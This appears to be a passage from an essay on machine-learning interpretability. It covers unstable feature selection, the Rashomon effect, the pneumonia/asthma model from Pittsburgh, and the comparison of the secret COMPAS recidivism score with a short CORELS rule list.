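Analysts often have more features than they want, so they let an algorithm choose among them. Stepwise selection repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the fit. The lasso fits all the coefficients together, with a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values, which makes many of them exactly zero. Both methods produce a shorter formula, which is easier to simulate.

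Suppose two blood tests, A and B, measure almost the same thing. In one sample of patients, A improves the fit slightly more, so stepwise selection includes A and leaves out B, which now adds almost nothing. If a few patients leave the sample, B may come out slightly ahead, and the model will contain B instead of A. Its predictions will hardly differ, but a person reading the formula will think a different test matters.

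The lasso has a similar weakness. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, note that it tends to keep only one of a group of highly correlated features, and that the choice of which one is arbitrary. They show that when two features are identical, the lasso has no unique solution. Suppose the best fit gives the two features a total weight of 1. The model can give all of it to the first feature, all of it to the second, or 0.7 to one and 0.3 to the other. The predictions are the same in each case, and so is the penalty, because the absolute values of the weights always add up to 1. This is an exception to the algorithmic transparency that Lipton attributes to linear models.

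Zou and Hastie's remedy, the elastic net, adds a second penalty on the squares of the coefficients. If two identical features share a total weight of 1, this penalty is 1² = 1 when one feature gets all the weight, 0.58 when the split is 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.5 when the split is equal. Identical features therefore get identical coefficients, and strongly correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together. Zou and Hastie had genetics in mind, where a data set may have thousands of genes and fewer than 100 samples. The lasso can then select at most as many genes as there are samples, and may drop most of a group of genes that work together. The elastic net keeps the group, but the formula is longer and each gene's coefficient shows only a share of the group's weight.

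### The Rashomon effect

Correlated features are one reason why quite different models can fit the same data equally well. Breiman (2001), a statistician known for his work on decision trees, called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime and tell very different stories about it. Choosing the best five features out of 30 for a linear regression means choosing among about 140,000 combinations, and usually many of them have an error within 1 percent of the lowest. Breiman illustrates this with three possible equations:

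y = 2.1 + 3.8x3 − 0.6x8 + 83.2x12 − 2.1x17 + 3.2x27  
y = −8.9 + 4.6x5 + 0.01x6 + 12.0x15 + 17.5x21 + 0.2x22  
y = −76.7 + 9.3x2 + 22.0x7 − 13.2x8 + 3.4x11 + 7.2x28

Only x8 appears in more than one of the equations. Each equation is easy to read, but each suggests that a different set of variables matters. Breiman expected the same problem when analysts cut a logistic regression from 15 features to four, as they commonly did. A slight change in the data could easily produce a different four-feature model.

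More complex models have this problem too. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, each time from different random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. Unstable coefficients are therefore a poor reason to prefer a neural network to a logistic regression.

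One of Breiman's remedies was to average many models. He cites a study of toxic and non-toxic chemicals in which an average of many four-feature logistic regressions was more accurate and more stable than a single one. But *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that many different averages may fit the data well, in which case the choice between averages is ambiguous, as the choice between models was. Averaging models with different features also loses the short formula that made each of them attractive.

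Researchers now try to examine the whole Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), these models can differ greatly in which features they rely on, how fair they are and what they predict for individual people. Two equally accurate credit models may therefore give different predictions for the same applicant, so the bank's choice of model could determine whether that applicant gets the loan.

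*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) applies this idea to logistic regressions with few features. On artificial data with 1,000 candidate features, its method saves a pool of 1,000 near-best models with up to ten features each. It then reports how often each feature appears in the pool, how often its coefficient is positive or negative, and how much the coefficient varies. If nearly every model uses a feature, the analyst has reason to think the feature is hard to replace. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) offers a simpler check with a dashboard that compares the chosen model's three most important features with the three that most often rank highest in the near-best models.

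How much the ranking of features changes when many good models are used instead of one depends on the data. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the ranking from the single best small tree with that from at least 10,000 good trees, using a score that is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On a diabetes data set the score was 0.71, so the best tree alone was a fair guide. On a bank data set it was −0.22, so the best tree alone was misleading. Using the best 100 trees raised the score for the bank data to 0.64.

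The Rashomon effect can also help people who want readable models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that if many different models are about equally accurate, some of them are likely to be simple. She expects this mainly where outcomes are noisy, as in medicine or criminal justice, because noise makes it hard to tell good models apart. Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. Rudin thinks this was because he counted only linear models and the unoptimised decision trees of his time as simple. If she is right, accurate models that people can read should be easier to find, but their features may still not be the ones that matter in the world.

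### Units and engineered features

Even after the features are chosen, a linear model's weights depend on how the analyst prepares those features. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, imagine a linear model for cancer that gives tumour size in square millimetres a weight of 0.3 and percentage growth a weight of 0.5, so growth seems to matter more. If size is measured in square centimetres instead, its weight becomes 30 and the order is reversed, though the predictions stay the same. Huber and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum of unlike quantities gives only a "quasi-explanation", and ask how many doctors would make life-critical decisions based on one.

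Their example is a good argument against ranking features by coefficient size, but a weaker one against reading each coefficient in its own units, since 0.3 per square millimetre equals 30 per square centimetre. Lipton also argues against such rankings because a feature with a large coefficient may have the same value for 95 percent of people and so explain few of the differences between them.

Analysts often standardise features to make their coefficients comparable. They subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the values vary. In the invented diabetes model, each point of body mass index adds 0.1 to the log-odds. If the standard deviation in the training data is five points, the standardised coefficient is 0.5. In a more varied population with a standard deviation of eight, it would be 0.8 for the same effect per point. A reader who sees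 only a coefficient of 0.5 for body mass index can't work out the effect per point without knowing the standard deviation used. Mumuni and Mumuni caution that preprocessing may improve accuracy without restoring interpretability, because it can change what an input means.

Other kinds of preprocessing change the features more thoroughly. Lipton mentions TF-IDF, a common way of turning documents into numbers. It multiplies how often a word occurs in a document by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer documents. The feature may still be called "refund", but its value for one customer's letter now depends on all the other letters. Dimensionality reduction replaces hundreds of features with a few mixtures of them, which may have no meaningful names. Linear models often need such preparation to compete with neural networks. Lipton cites his own work on clinical time series, in which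 linear models could approach a network's accuracy only by giving up decomposability. He suggests that people may have to choose between a linear model with features they can't interpret and a neural network that uses simple features.

### Understanding of a model and understanding with a model

In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) replies directly to Lipton by distinguishing understanding of a model from understanding with a model. Understanding of a model means grasping the function it computes, for example by seeing how changes in the input affect the output. Understanding with a model means using it to learn about whatever the data describe. Räz accepts that linear models depend heavily on how features are chosen and prepared, and he calls this a real problem. But he classes it as a problem of understanding with the model, because once training has stopped, the function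 is as clear as any other linear function.

This is convincing for the flu example. The model without age gives every vaccinated person a risk of 11.7 percent and everybody else 9.0 percent, and those two numbers describe the function completely. Someone who infers that the vaccine causes flu has understood the model but drawn a false conclusion about the world. Similarly, in the brain sensor example, the weight of −1 on the heartbeat sensor accurately describes how the output responds to that sensor. Lipton had made much the same distinction on KDnuggets, where he wrote that an interpretation might explain a model's behaviour without giving much insight into the causes behind the data.

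But knowing a model's function is not enough to know how it behaves in practice, because that also depends on the people it is applied to. In the flu model with age, vaccinated people get higher predictions on average than unvaccinated people, 11.7 percent against 9.0, even though the coefficient for vaccination is −0.69. This is because the model also adds 1.85 for old age, and most vaccinated people are old. The coefficient and the averages both describe the model's output, and neither depends on whether vaccines work. Similarly, anyone checking whether a credit model gives one group of applicants worse scores than another needs to know about the applicants as well as the formula.

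Räz's classification fits the Rashomon effect less well. Suppose a rejected applicant asks why the bank uses one debt measure and not an equally predictive one. The answer depends on how training and feature selection produced this model when others were available. It isn't a fact about the world, and it can't be found in the fitted function. Räz reasonably sets questions about training aside as a separate subject, but they are still questions about the model.

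Räz's reply is weakest for engineered features. Anyone can calculate the output of a logistic regression from a value for "component 1", but a patient supplies a medical history, not that value. The function from the history to the probability includes all the preprocessing, and it may be nonlinear and hard to put into words. In that case the model is opaque to the patient, even if its last step is a short sum. Räz also concedes that people can stop understanding a linear model when it has too many inputs. He analyses linear regression and leaves classification for later work. His point that the same change in an input always produces the same change in the output therefore holds for logistic regression only when the output is measured in log-odds.

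It is therefore wrong to call a logistic regression "not fully transparent" if the model is small, its features are in familiar units and the question is how it turns them into a probability. The phrase is right when the features are unreadable or too numerous, or when the question is why the model includes these features and not others. If it means that the coefficients do not reveal causes, it is true, but it applies equally to a neural network fitted to the same data. Rudin recommends that researchers look for causes with causal inference methods that do not depend on any one model, instead of relying on a single model's coefficients.

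Understanding a model can nevertheless help people find errors in their data. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using dispatchers' notes and records of electrical equipment going back to the 1880s. More complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and her team could show the logistic regressions to the power company's engineers. The engineers could object to a coefficient because they could read it and already knew a lot about manholes. Their comments helped the team correct the data and reformulate the problem, which made the predictions more accurate.

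## Pneumonia and asthma: reading a model takes prior knowledge

The engineers in New York could correct a logistic regression because they knew about manholes. The best-known medical example comes from a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh, in which models learned to predict a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a readable model exposed the problem and why the project then gave up its most accurate model.

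### Whom to treat at home

In 1987 pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States and cost over $3 billion. Doctors can treat mild cases at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable for the patient. The Pittsburgh project therefore looked for a model that could identify patients with a very low risk of death. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the ideal as a model that needs only a few findings and that a doctor can work through on paper, which makes it simulatable in Lipton's terms.

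The main data set covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11 percent of them died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model, including a logistic regression, a neural network and a set of if-then rules, on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For each model, they counted how many of the patients it predicted would survive had died. When they set each model to predict survival for about 30 percent of the patients, fewer than 1.5 percent of that group had died. When they varied the size of the group from 10 to 60 percent of patients, the error rates of all eight models stayed within one percentage point of each other.

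The models differed much more in size. The smallest, a logistic regression with nine features, had ten parameters, while the neural network had about 600 weights.

The network did better than logistic regression on another measure, AUC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so giving it up meant losing some accuracy. According to Caruana and colleagues, the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher on the 14,199 patients. On the project's other data set, it was 0.86 against 0.77. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) describe this second data set in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. It covered 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia, including people treated at home. They argue that for such a common and costly disease, even small gains in accuracy are likely to improve care significantly.

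### The asthma rule

The rule-based models consisted of simple statements, for example that a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood will survive. Caruana and colleagues report that, on one of the data sets, this method learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

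Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of asthmatic patients would die at home, 5 percent die in intensive care, and 11 percent of all other patients die. If every asthmatic patient goes to intensive care, the records show only the 5 percent death rate. A logistic regression with asthma as its only feature would give asthma a coefficient of ln(0.05 / 0.95) − ln(0.11 / 0.89) = −2.94 + 2.09 = −0.85. The negative coefficient correctly predicts that asthmatic patients who get the usual care are less likely to die than other patients. But a doctor who takes it as a reason to send an asthmatic patient home raises that patient's risk of death from 5 to 20 percent.

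Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997 that they were assuming patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They had to assume this because the main data set contained no patients treated at home. Sending patients home at random would have produced better data, but they considered this unethical. The assumption was false for patients with asthma, and the researchers noticed because they could read the rule.

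The project's papers of 1995 and 1997 list asthma as an input but do not mention the asthma rule. The 2015 account comes from Caruana, who had worked on the project two decades earlier. The pattern itself is well supported, because it appeared again in a new model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the same 14,199 records. Intensive care is a plausible explanation, but the 2015 paper does not test it and gives no figures on how hospitals treated asthmatic patients.

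### Why the project rejected the neural network

The researchers assumed that if the rule-based method had learned the asthma pattern, the network had learned it too. They could have tried to repair the network by retraining it without asthmatic patients, removing asthma from its inputs, or relabelling every asthmatic patient as a death. Removing asthma might not have been enough, because wheezing and chronic lung disease were also inputs and could have carried some of the same information.

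They were more worried about patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. Cooper and colleagues had already pointed out in 1997 that it is hard to inspect a trained neural network to see what it has learned, or to add medical expertise missing from the data. The project's researchers decided to go ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct this by changing one coefficient from negative to zero or positive.

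The researchers could also have tested the network without looking inside it, by switching the asthma input from "no" to "yes" and watching the output. The network had only 63 inputs, and some of those were two versions of the same measurement, so this test would have been feasible and would probably have exposed the asthma pattern. It would have been less reliable for patterns that depend on several inputs at once.

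### One curve for each feature

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, the kind of model whose curves people used in the bicycle experiments. For a probability, it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

where f1 to fn are the curves. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, the curve has only two points and tells the reader no more than a coefficient would.

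The researchers built each curve from many small decision trees that used only that curve's feature. They repeated the training on 100 random samples of the patients, averaged the results, and used the variation between samples to draw error bars. They also shifted each curve so that its average over the training patients was zero. A value above zero means a higher risk than average, and deleting a curve doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall.

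A fuller version of the model adds joint effects for ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, each shown as a heatmap. Together with the 46 single features, these make 56 terms.

| Model | AUC on the pneumonia data |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a weighted sum of simple models) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
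| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small. Caruana and colleagues did not include the old neural network in this comparison, but if it was about 0.02 better than logistic regression, the additive model's accuracy was close to the network's.

The model's baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10 percent. The age curve is flat at −0.27 until about 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. For a patient whose other terms add up to zero, this means a risk of about 8 percent at 40 and 14 percent at 86. The graph for asthma steps down, so asthma lowers the predicted risk. An expert can delete this term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also show a lower risk, which the project had not noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received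 earlier or more aggressive care.

### What a reader without medical knowledge would have seen

Someone who knew statistics but no medicine would have found nothing wrong with the asthma coefficient. Its sign was clear, everyone knows what the feature means, and its effect on the prediction was easy to calculate. In the additive model, the graph for cancer steps up and the graph for asthma steps down. Only someone who knows about both diseases would find the first sensible and the second alarming.

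Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. The asthmatic patients among them would also have gone to intensive care and mostly survived, so the predictions would have looked accurate. Correcting the coefficient would probably have made the test score slightly worse. In slides for a talk on transparent machine learning, Caruana (2017) imagined a model with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95, and asked whether it was safe to use. He answered no, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit the model.

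Even the pneumonia specialists on the project apparently overlooked chronic lung disease and chest pain. Larger models are also harder to check. Caruana and colleagues trained a similar model, with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They explain its predictions for three patients by showing the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most. A doctor can judge those six terms, but a misleading one could easily go unread among the thousands of others.

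### Where medical knowledge enters

Medical knowledge shaped these models before anyone looked at a coefficient. Clinical experts chose the 46 features from more than 250, keeping those with a known or suspected connection to death from pneumonia. They excluded patients with HIV, whose pneumonia has different causes. They also divided measurements such as age into ranges that made sense to doctors, which lost some information. When Caruana and colleagues trained the additive model on these ranges instead of the original numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which was most of its lead over logistic regression.

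The coding can also mislead people who do not know about it. In the additive model, the risk is high for heart rates below 30 and above 125, and roughly flat between 40 and 120. The data contain no heart rates between 40 and 120, so the flat part of the curve is not based on any patients. The hospital database recorded both normal and missing values as 0, and 91 percent of patients had a 0. A reader who sees only the curve might conclude that a rate of 50 is as safe as one of 110.

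Developers can also use medical knowledge to constrain a model during training. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023), an assessment of interpretable models in health care, mentions monotonicity as one such constraint. It can require, for example, that the predicted risk never fall as a certain feature rises. In a logistic regression, this would keep the coefficient for asthma from being negative. Because the coefficient that best fits the records is negative, training would set it to exactly zero. The model would no longer predict a lower risk because a patient has asthma, but it would not predict a higher one either, since the records do not show what happens to asthmatic patients at home.

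Someone must also know in advance which features to constrain. This constraint would be wrong for body temperature, because very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous. More generally, Gambhir and colleagues write that building knowledge into a model makes the model easier to relate to established science, but if that knowledge is wrong, the model cannot fit data that contradict it.

Finally, people need medical knowledge to judge and repair the finished model. A doctor who believes the negative asthma coefficient is misleading can set it to zero for that reason alone, but to make it positive, the doctor has to choose a number based on something other than these records.

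### Structure and domain knowledge

In Gambhir and colleagues' terms, a reader interprets the model by working out how the asthma coefficient changes the prediction, and explains it by recognising the coefficient as an effect of intensive care. They consider interpretation necessary for explanation, because people have to identify some part or behaviour of a model before they can compare it with what they know. People fairly often interpret a model without explaining it, as the reader who knows statistics but no medicine would here.

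Other authors use the same words differently. Grote uses "explainable" for post-hoc methods and "interpretable" for models that are simple or constrained by design. An "explainable" model in medicine may therefore be a black box with an explanation attached, whereas for Gambhir and colleagues it is a model whose content people can connect with established science. Caruana and colleagues prefer "intelligible". Gambhir and colleagues say it remains an open question whether their definitions are good.

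### Missing evidence or opacity?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to a phenomenon limits our understanding of that phenomenon more than the model's opacity does. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty". A neural network that classifies skin lesions can help people understand skin disease even if nobody can follow its calculation, because medical research has already connected the appearance of lesions with disease. A network trained to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces has no comparable evidence behind it, and knowing all its weights would not provide any.

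The asthma case supports Sullivan in one respect. The logistic regression was completely open, but its asthma coefficient would mislead anyone who did not know how hospitals treated asthmatic patients. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) complains that people blame neural networks for problems that all supervised learning shares. Linear models also fail to separate essential correlations from spurious ones.

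In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Räz and Beisbart reply to Sullivan that whether people can understand a phenomenon using a model they do not understand depends on what "understanding" means. In a weak sense, people can gain some understanding this way, but then Sullivan's claim is not very strong. If understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it, Räz and Beisbart argue, a poor understanding of the model hinders that understanding.

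The pneumonia project gives a practical reason to agree with Räz and Beisbart. Missing evidence about treatment at home made the asthma coefficient misleading, but the researchers knew which evidence was missing because they had read the rule. With the neural network, they could only guess at similar problems, as they did with pregnancy.

### Plausible stories

A readable model also makes it easy to invent explanations. Lipton describes people who check a linear model's weights against intuition, and warns that this way of interpreting it may be specious. Such a check catches only errors that look odd. In the invented example, intensive care reduced the death rate of asthmatic patients from 20 to 5 percent. If the rate had fallen only to 12 percent, the asthma coefficient would have been +0.10. A doctor would probably have accepted this value, since asthma should raise the risk, but it greatly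 understates the danger of sending such a patient home.

Such stories come to mind easily for the age curve in the additive model. The risk jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may be related to retirement, which can change people's activity, insurance and willingness to seek care. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. The risk also dips above age 100. They think this is probably due to chance, because the data include few patients that old, but they also mention that some people may be genetically suited to a long life. They present all this as speculation, and warn that details of the curves may come from chance, from correlated features or from features missing from the data.

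Gambhir and colleagues recommend guarding against confirmation bias by deciding, before looking at a model, which findings would lead one to reject it, investigate further or announce a discovery. If a model relies on the expected features, that shows only that it matches expectations, which may be wrong. They imagine a physicist before the 1920s whose software fits a formula to gravitational data and returns Newton's law with a small extra term. The physicist could blame the software's preference for certain formulas, trust the model less, or conclude that Newton's theory is incomplete. The last would have been right, because general relativity adds a term of that form.

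The asthma coefficient was an error to delete, but if intensive care explains it, it was also evidence that aggressive treatment saved lives.

### Grote on simple models in hospitals

Grote considers opacity in medicine a problem when it hinders making sure that a model works outside its training data or helping doctors make good decisions with it. If doctors can see what a model relies on, they have a better basis for overruling it. But many diseases have no known reliable biological marker, so even an expert may be unable to tell whether a relationship in the model is causal or accidental. Grote also doubts that busy clinicians can absorb much more information, and cites the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as a reason for concern.

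Grote distinguishes two forms of interpretability by design. The strong form uses simple models such as logistic regressions and decision trees, while the moderate form combines deep learning with parts that people can interpret. The strong form may not be feasible for tasks such as reading medical images, where deep networks have done far better. Grote's example of the moderate form is a network by Alina Barnett and colleagues that assesses lesions in mammograms by comparing them with typical cases. Radiologists had marked the edges of lesions in some of the training images so that the network would use clinically relevant features. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that it is unclear how well an unconstrained network would have done, or whether doctors make fewer mistakes with this one.

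Another philosopher, Alex John London, would judge medical models the way regulators judge drugs, preferably by randomised trials and without requiring anyone to understand how the models work. Grote objects that a model's performance may not carry over from one hospital to the next. A model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting.

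A pneumonia trial would have measured the right thing, which is how patients fare when doctors use the model. Cooper and colleagues suggested one in 1997, in which only some of the doctors would have access to the model's predictions. But a trial could have revealed the asthma problem only if asthmatic patients were harmed, whereas reading the model beforehand put nobody at risk. A trial might also have missed the problem if few asthmatic patients took part.

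Even where a readable model is less accurate, Grote would prefer one that people understand reasonably well and that performs steadily across hospitals to one that does very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. Grote treats this partly as a value judgement, and accepts that new models could change the difference in accuracy. On the pneumonia data, there was little trade-off by 2015, because the additive model, which doctors could read and edit, was more accurate than the random forest and LogitBoost.

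## Predicting reoffending: a secret score and a short rule list

The Pittsburgh researchers rejected their neural network because nobody could understand it, even though they had all its weights. Many American courts use a risk score called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which outsiders can't understand because its maker keeps the weights secret. It estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and judges use it in decisions about bail and parole. Researchers have since published a model with three if-then rules that predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

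### A formula without its weights

Northpointe, the company that created COMPAS, has disclosed the form of the calculation. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, quote the formula for the risk of violent crime, which in slightly tidier notation is

risk = −w1 × age − w2 × age at first arrest + w3 × history of violence + w4 × vocation and education + w5 × history of noncompliance

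The w's are weights, and Northpointe has not published their values. The last three inputs are subscales, each of which condenses several questionnaire items into one number. The documentation lists the items behind each subscale but not how COMPAS combines them. A similar formula gives the general risk of reoffending. The program converts each result into a score from 1 to 10, relative to a local population. COMPAS uses 137 variables, and some, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, reflect a person's economic position more than any crime.

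If the documentation is right, COMPAS is a linear model, and each extra year of age lowers the risk score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this by finding the lowest raw score at each age in ProPublica's data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. These scores should belong to people with no criminal history who were arrested for the first time at their current age, because everything except age then adds as little as possible. In a linear model, the scores would lie on a straight line, but the general score seems to fall by 0.056 a year up to the age of about 33, by 0.032 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

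The evidence for this is indirect. Rudin and colleagues had no data on 22 of the questionnaire items, and they fitted the curve for the general score to just 100 people. Only Northpointe could confirm or refute their result. The researchers see this as the main problem with a secret model, because a mistake in its description can go unnoticed for years.

The shape of the age curve matters for a well-known dispute. In 2016 ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, which Northpointe denied. ProPublica's evidence included a logistic regression in which Black defendants had higher scores even after allowing for sex and criminal history. According to Rudin and colleagues, this regression treated the effect of age as a straight line. If one group of defendants is younger on average, and young people's scores are higher than a straight line allows, the regression can produce a positive coefficient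 for race that is due to age. After subtracting their curved age term, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. They don't conclude that COMPAS is fair, and they note that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition of fairness.

### Three rules and a default

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, trained a model on the same Broward County data. Their algorithm, CORELS, found this list:

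1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. The list predicts an arrest for a man of 19, whatever his record. For a man of 30, it predicts no arrest if he has three prior offences, but an arrest if he has four. The only features are age, sex and the number of prior offences.

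Finding such a short list is hard, because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of candidate rules. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. CORELS builds lists from the top down. Once a rule has settled some cases, no later rule can change them, so any mistakes among those cases will remain in every longer list with the same beginning. If a beginning already costs more than the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards it together with all its continuations. It also recognises when two beginnings contain the same rules in a different order, and keeps only the more accurate one. When no candidates remain, the best list found is certain to be the best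 possible one for the training data, given the candidate rules and λ. On the Broward County data this took less than a minute.

The certificate covers only the training data, so Angelino and colleagues also tested the method on cases outside that data. They report that the rule lists were about as accurate as COMPAS and random forests, which here means right about two times in three. In a 2018 analysis, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time in Broward County, and that a logistic regression using only age and the number of past convictions was right about 67 percent of the time. Predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right about 55 percent of the time.

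COMPAS ranks people from 1 to 10, while the rule list only answers yes or no, so comparing them requires choosing a cut-off on the COMPAS scale. The list is also less useful to a judge who wants to tell a moderate risk from a high one. Angelino and colleagues warn against using their models to make policy, since the models are not causal and don't account for the different harms of wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing someone. Because the rule list is public, people can also see that it predicts an arrest for every man under 21, and many would object to that.

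### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, people's lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of machine learning. COMPAS is opaque mainly because of secrecy. Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if Northpointe published it.

Even if the method behind the secret score were published, a defendant would have to understand weighted sums, subscales and a score relative to the local population. The experiments with coefficients suggest that many people would struggle. This opacity comes from a lack of training, and a lawyer who hired a statistician could overcome it. The rule list requires hardly any training, though the reader must know what counts as a prior offence. A large neural network would remain opaque even if it were published and the reader had studied statistics,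 because its own developers can't put into words what it does with its inputs.

Secrecy can also lead to complexity. If a secret model has only a few features, competitors can work it out from its predictions, so a company has a reason to add more. Rudin makes this point in an appendix on the two types of black box, the secret and the overly complicated. She classes COMPAS as secret only, but her paper with Wang and Coker lists COMPAS's complexity as a separate problem. Both can be right, since 137 entries are hard to check even if a formula with five terms is easy to understand.

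*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) states that secrecy may violate defendants' right to due process, makes it difficult to ensure that a score was calculated from correct inputs, and leaves defendants without any independent guarantee that the model is fair or works well.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and other institutions should use models that people can read, instead of black boxes with post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it. A simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and if it is right 90 percent of the time, a defendant cannot know whether his case is among the other 10 percent. An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions using different features.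 Rudin considers ProPublica's regression an example, because it used race to account for scores that may not depend on race.

Judges also need to combine a risk score with facts the model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are supposed to allow for it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Anyone who reads the rule list can see that it also leaves out the charge.

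She also argues that longer forms leave more room for typing errors. If clerks get 1 percent of all entries wrong, independently of each other, a form with 130 entries has a 27 percent chance (0.99^130) of being free of errors, so almost three forms in four contain a mistake. With three entries, only 3 percent of forms do. The comparison slightly overstates COMPAS's disadvantage, because most single mistakes would hardly change its score, while a wrong age can reverse the rule list's prediction. But a defendant who sees the list can notice a wrong age and tell how it affects the prediction.

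Rudin proposes a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

One objection is that companies will not develop models they have to give away. Rudin, Wang and Coker accept that Northpointe put years of work into COMPAS and that protecting such work encourages research. They reply that academics have always been willing to work on criminal justice, and that academic models predict at least as well. This reply is less convincing for products that need expensive data, and Rudin concedes that a law applied too broadly could drive industry away from useful work.

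Defenders of secrecy also fear that people will manipulate a score once they know how it works. Rudin answers that a well-designed score is hard to manipulate, because people should have to become more creditworthy to improve their credit score. The rule list is fairly safe from manipulation, since nobody can change their age or past record.

A company could also keep its model secret and tell each person what would have changed the decision, for example that they would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. Rudin objects that there are usually several such changes and the company doesn't know which is easiest for the applicant. Saving money is easier than finding a better job for some people but harder for others.

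### Whether accuracy suffers

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is mainly about tables of meaningful features, such as age and prior offences, where she often finds no significant difference in accuracy between simple and complex methods. In 2018 FICO asked contestants to train a black box on credit data and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize. She also thinks published comparisons exaggerate the differences, because journals often reject papers that report no improvement and researchers put less effort into tuning the methods they want to beat.

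Some evidence points the other way. On the Pittsburgh project's second data set, the neural network clearly beat logistic regression, although nobody compared it with a modern additive model there. Images are a harder test because a single pixel means little. Rudin recommends networks like the one for mammograms, which add up an image's similarities to typical examples. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But learned layers still compute each similarity, and a person can't check that computation the way they can check a rule about prior offences. Rudin's claim that she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box depends partly on using "interpretable" broadly enough to include these networks.

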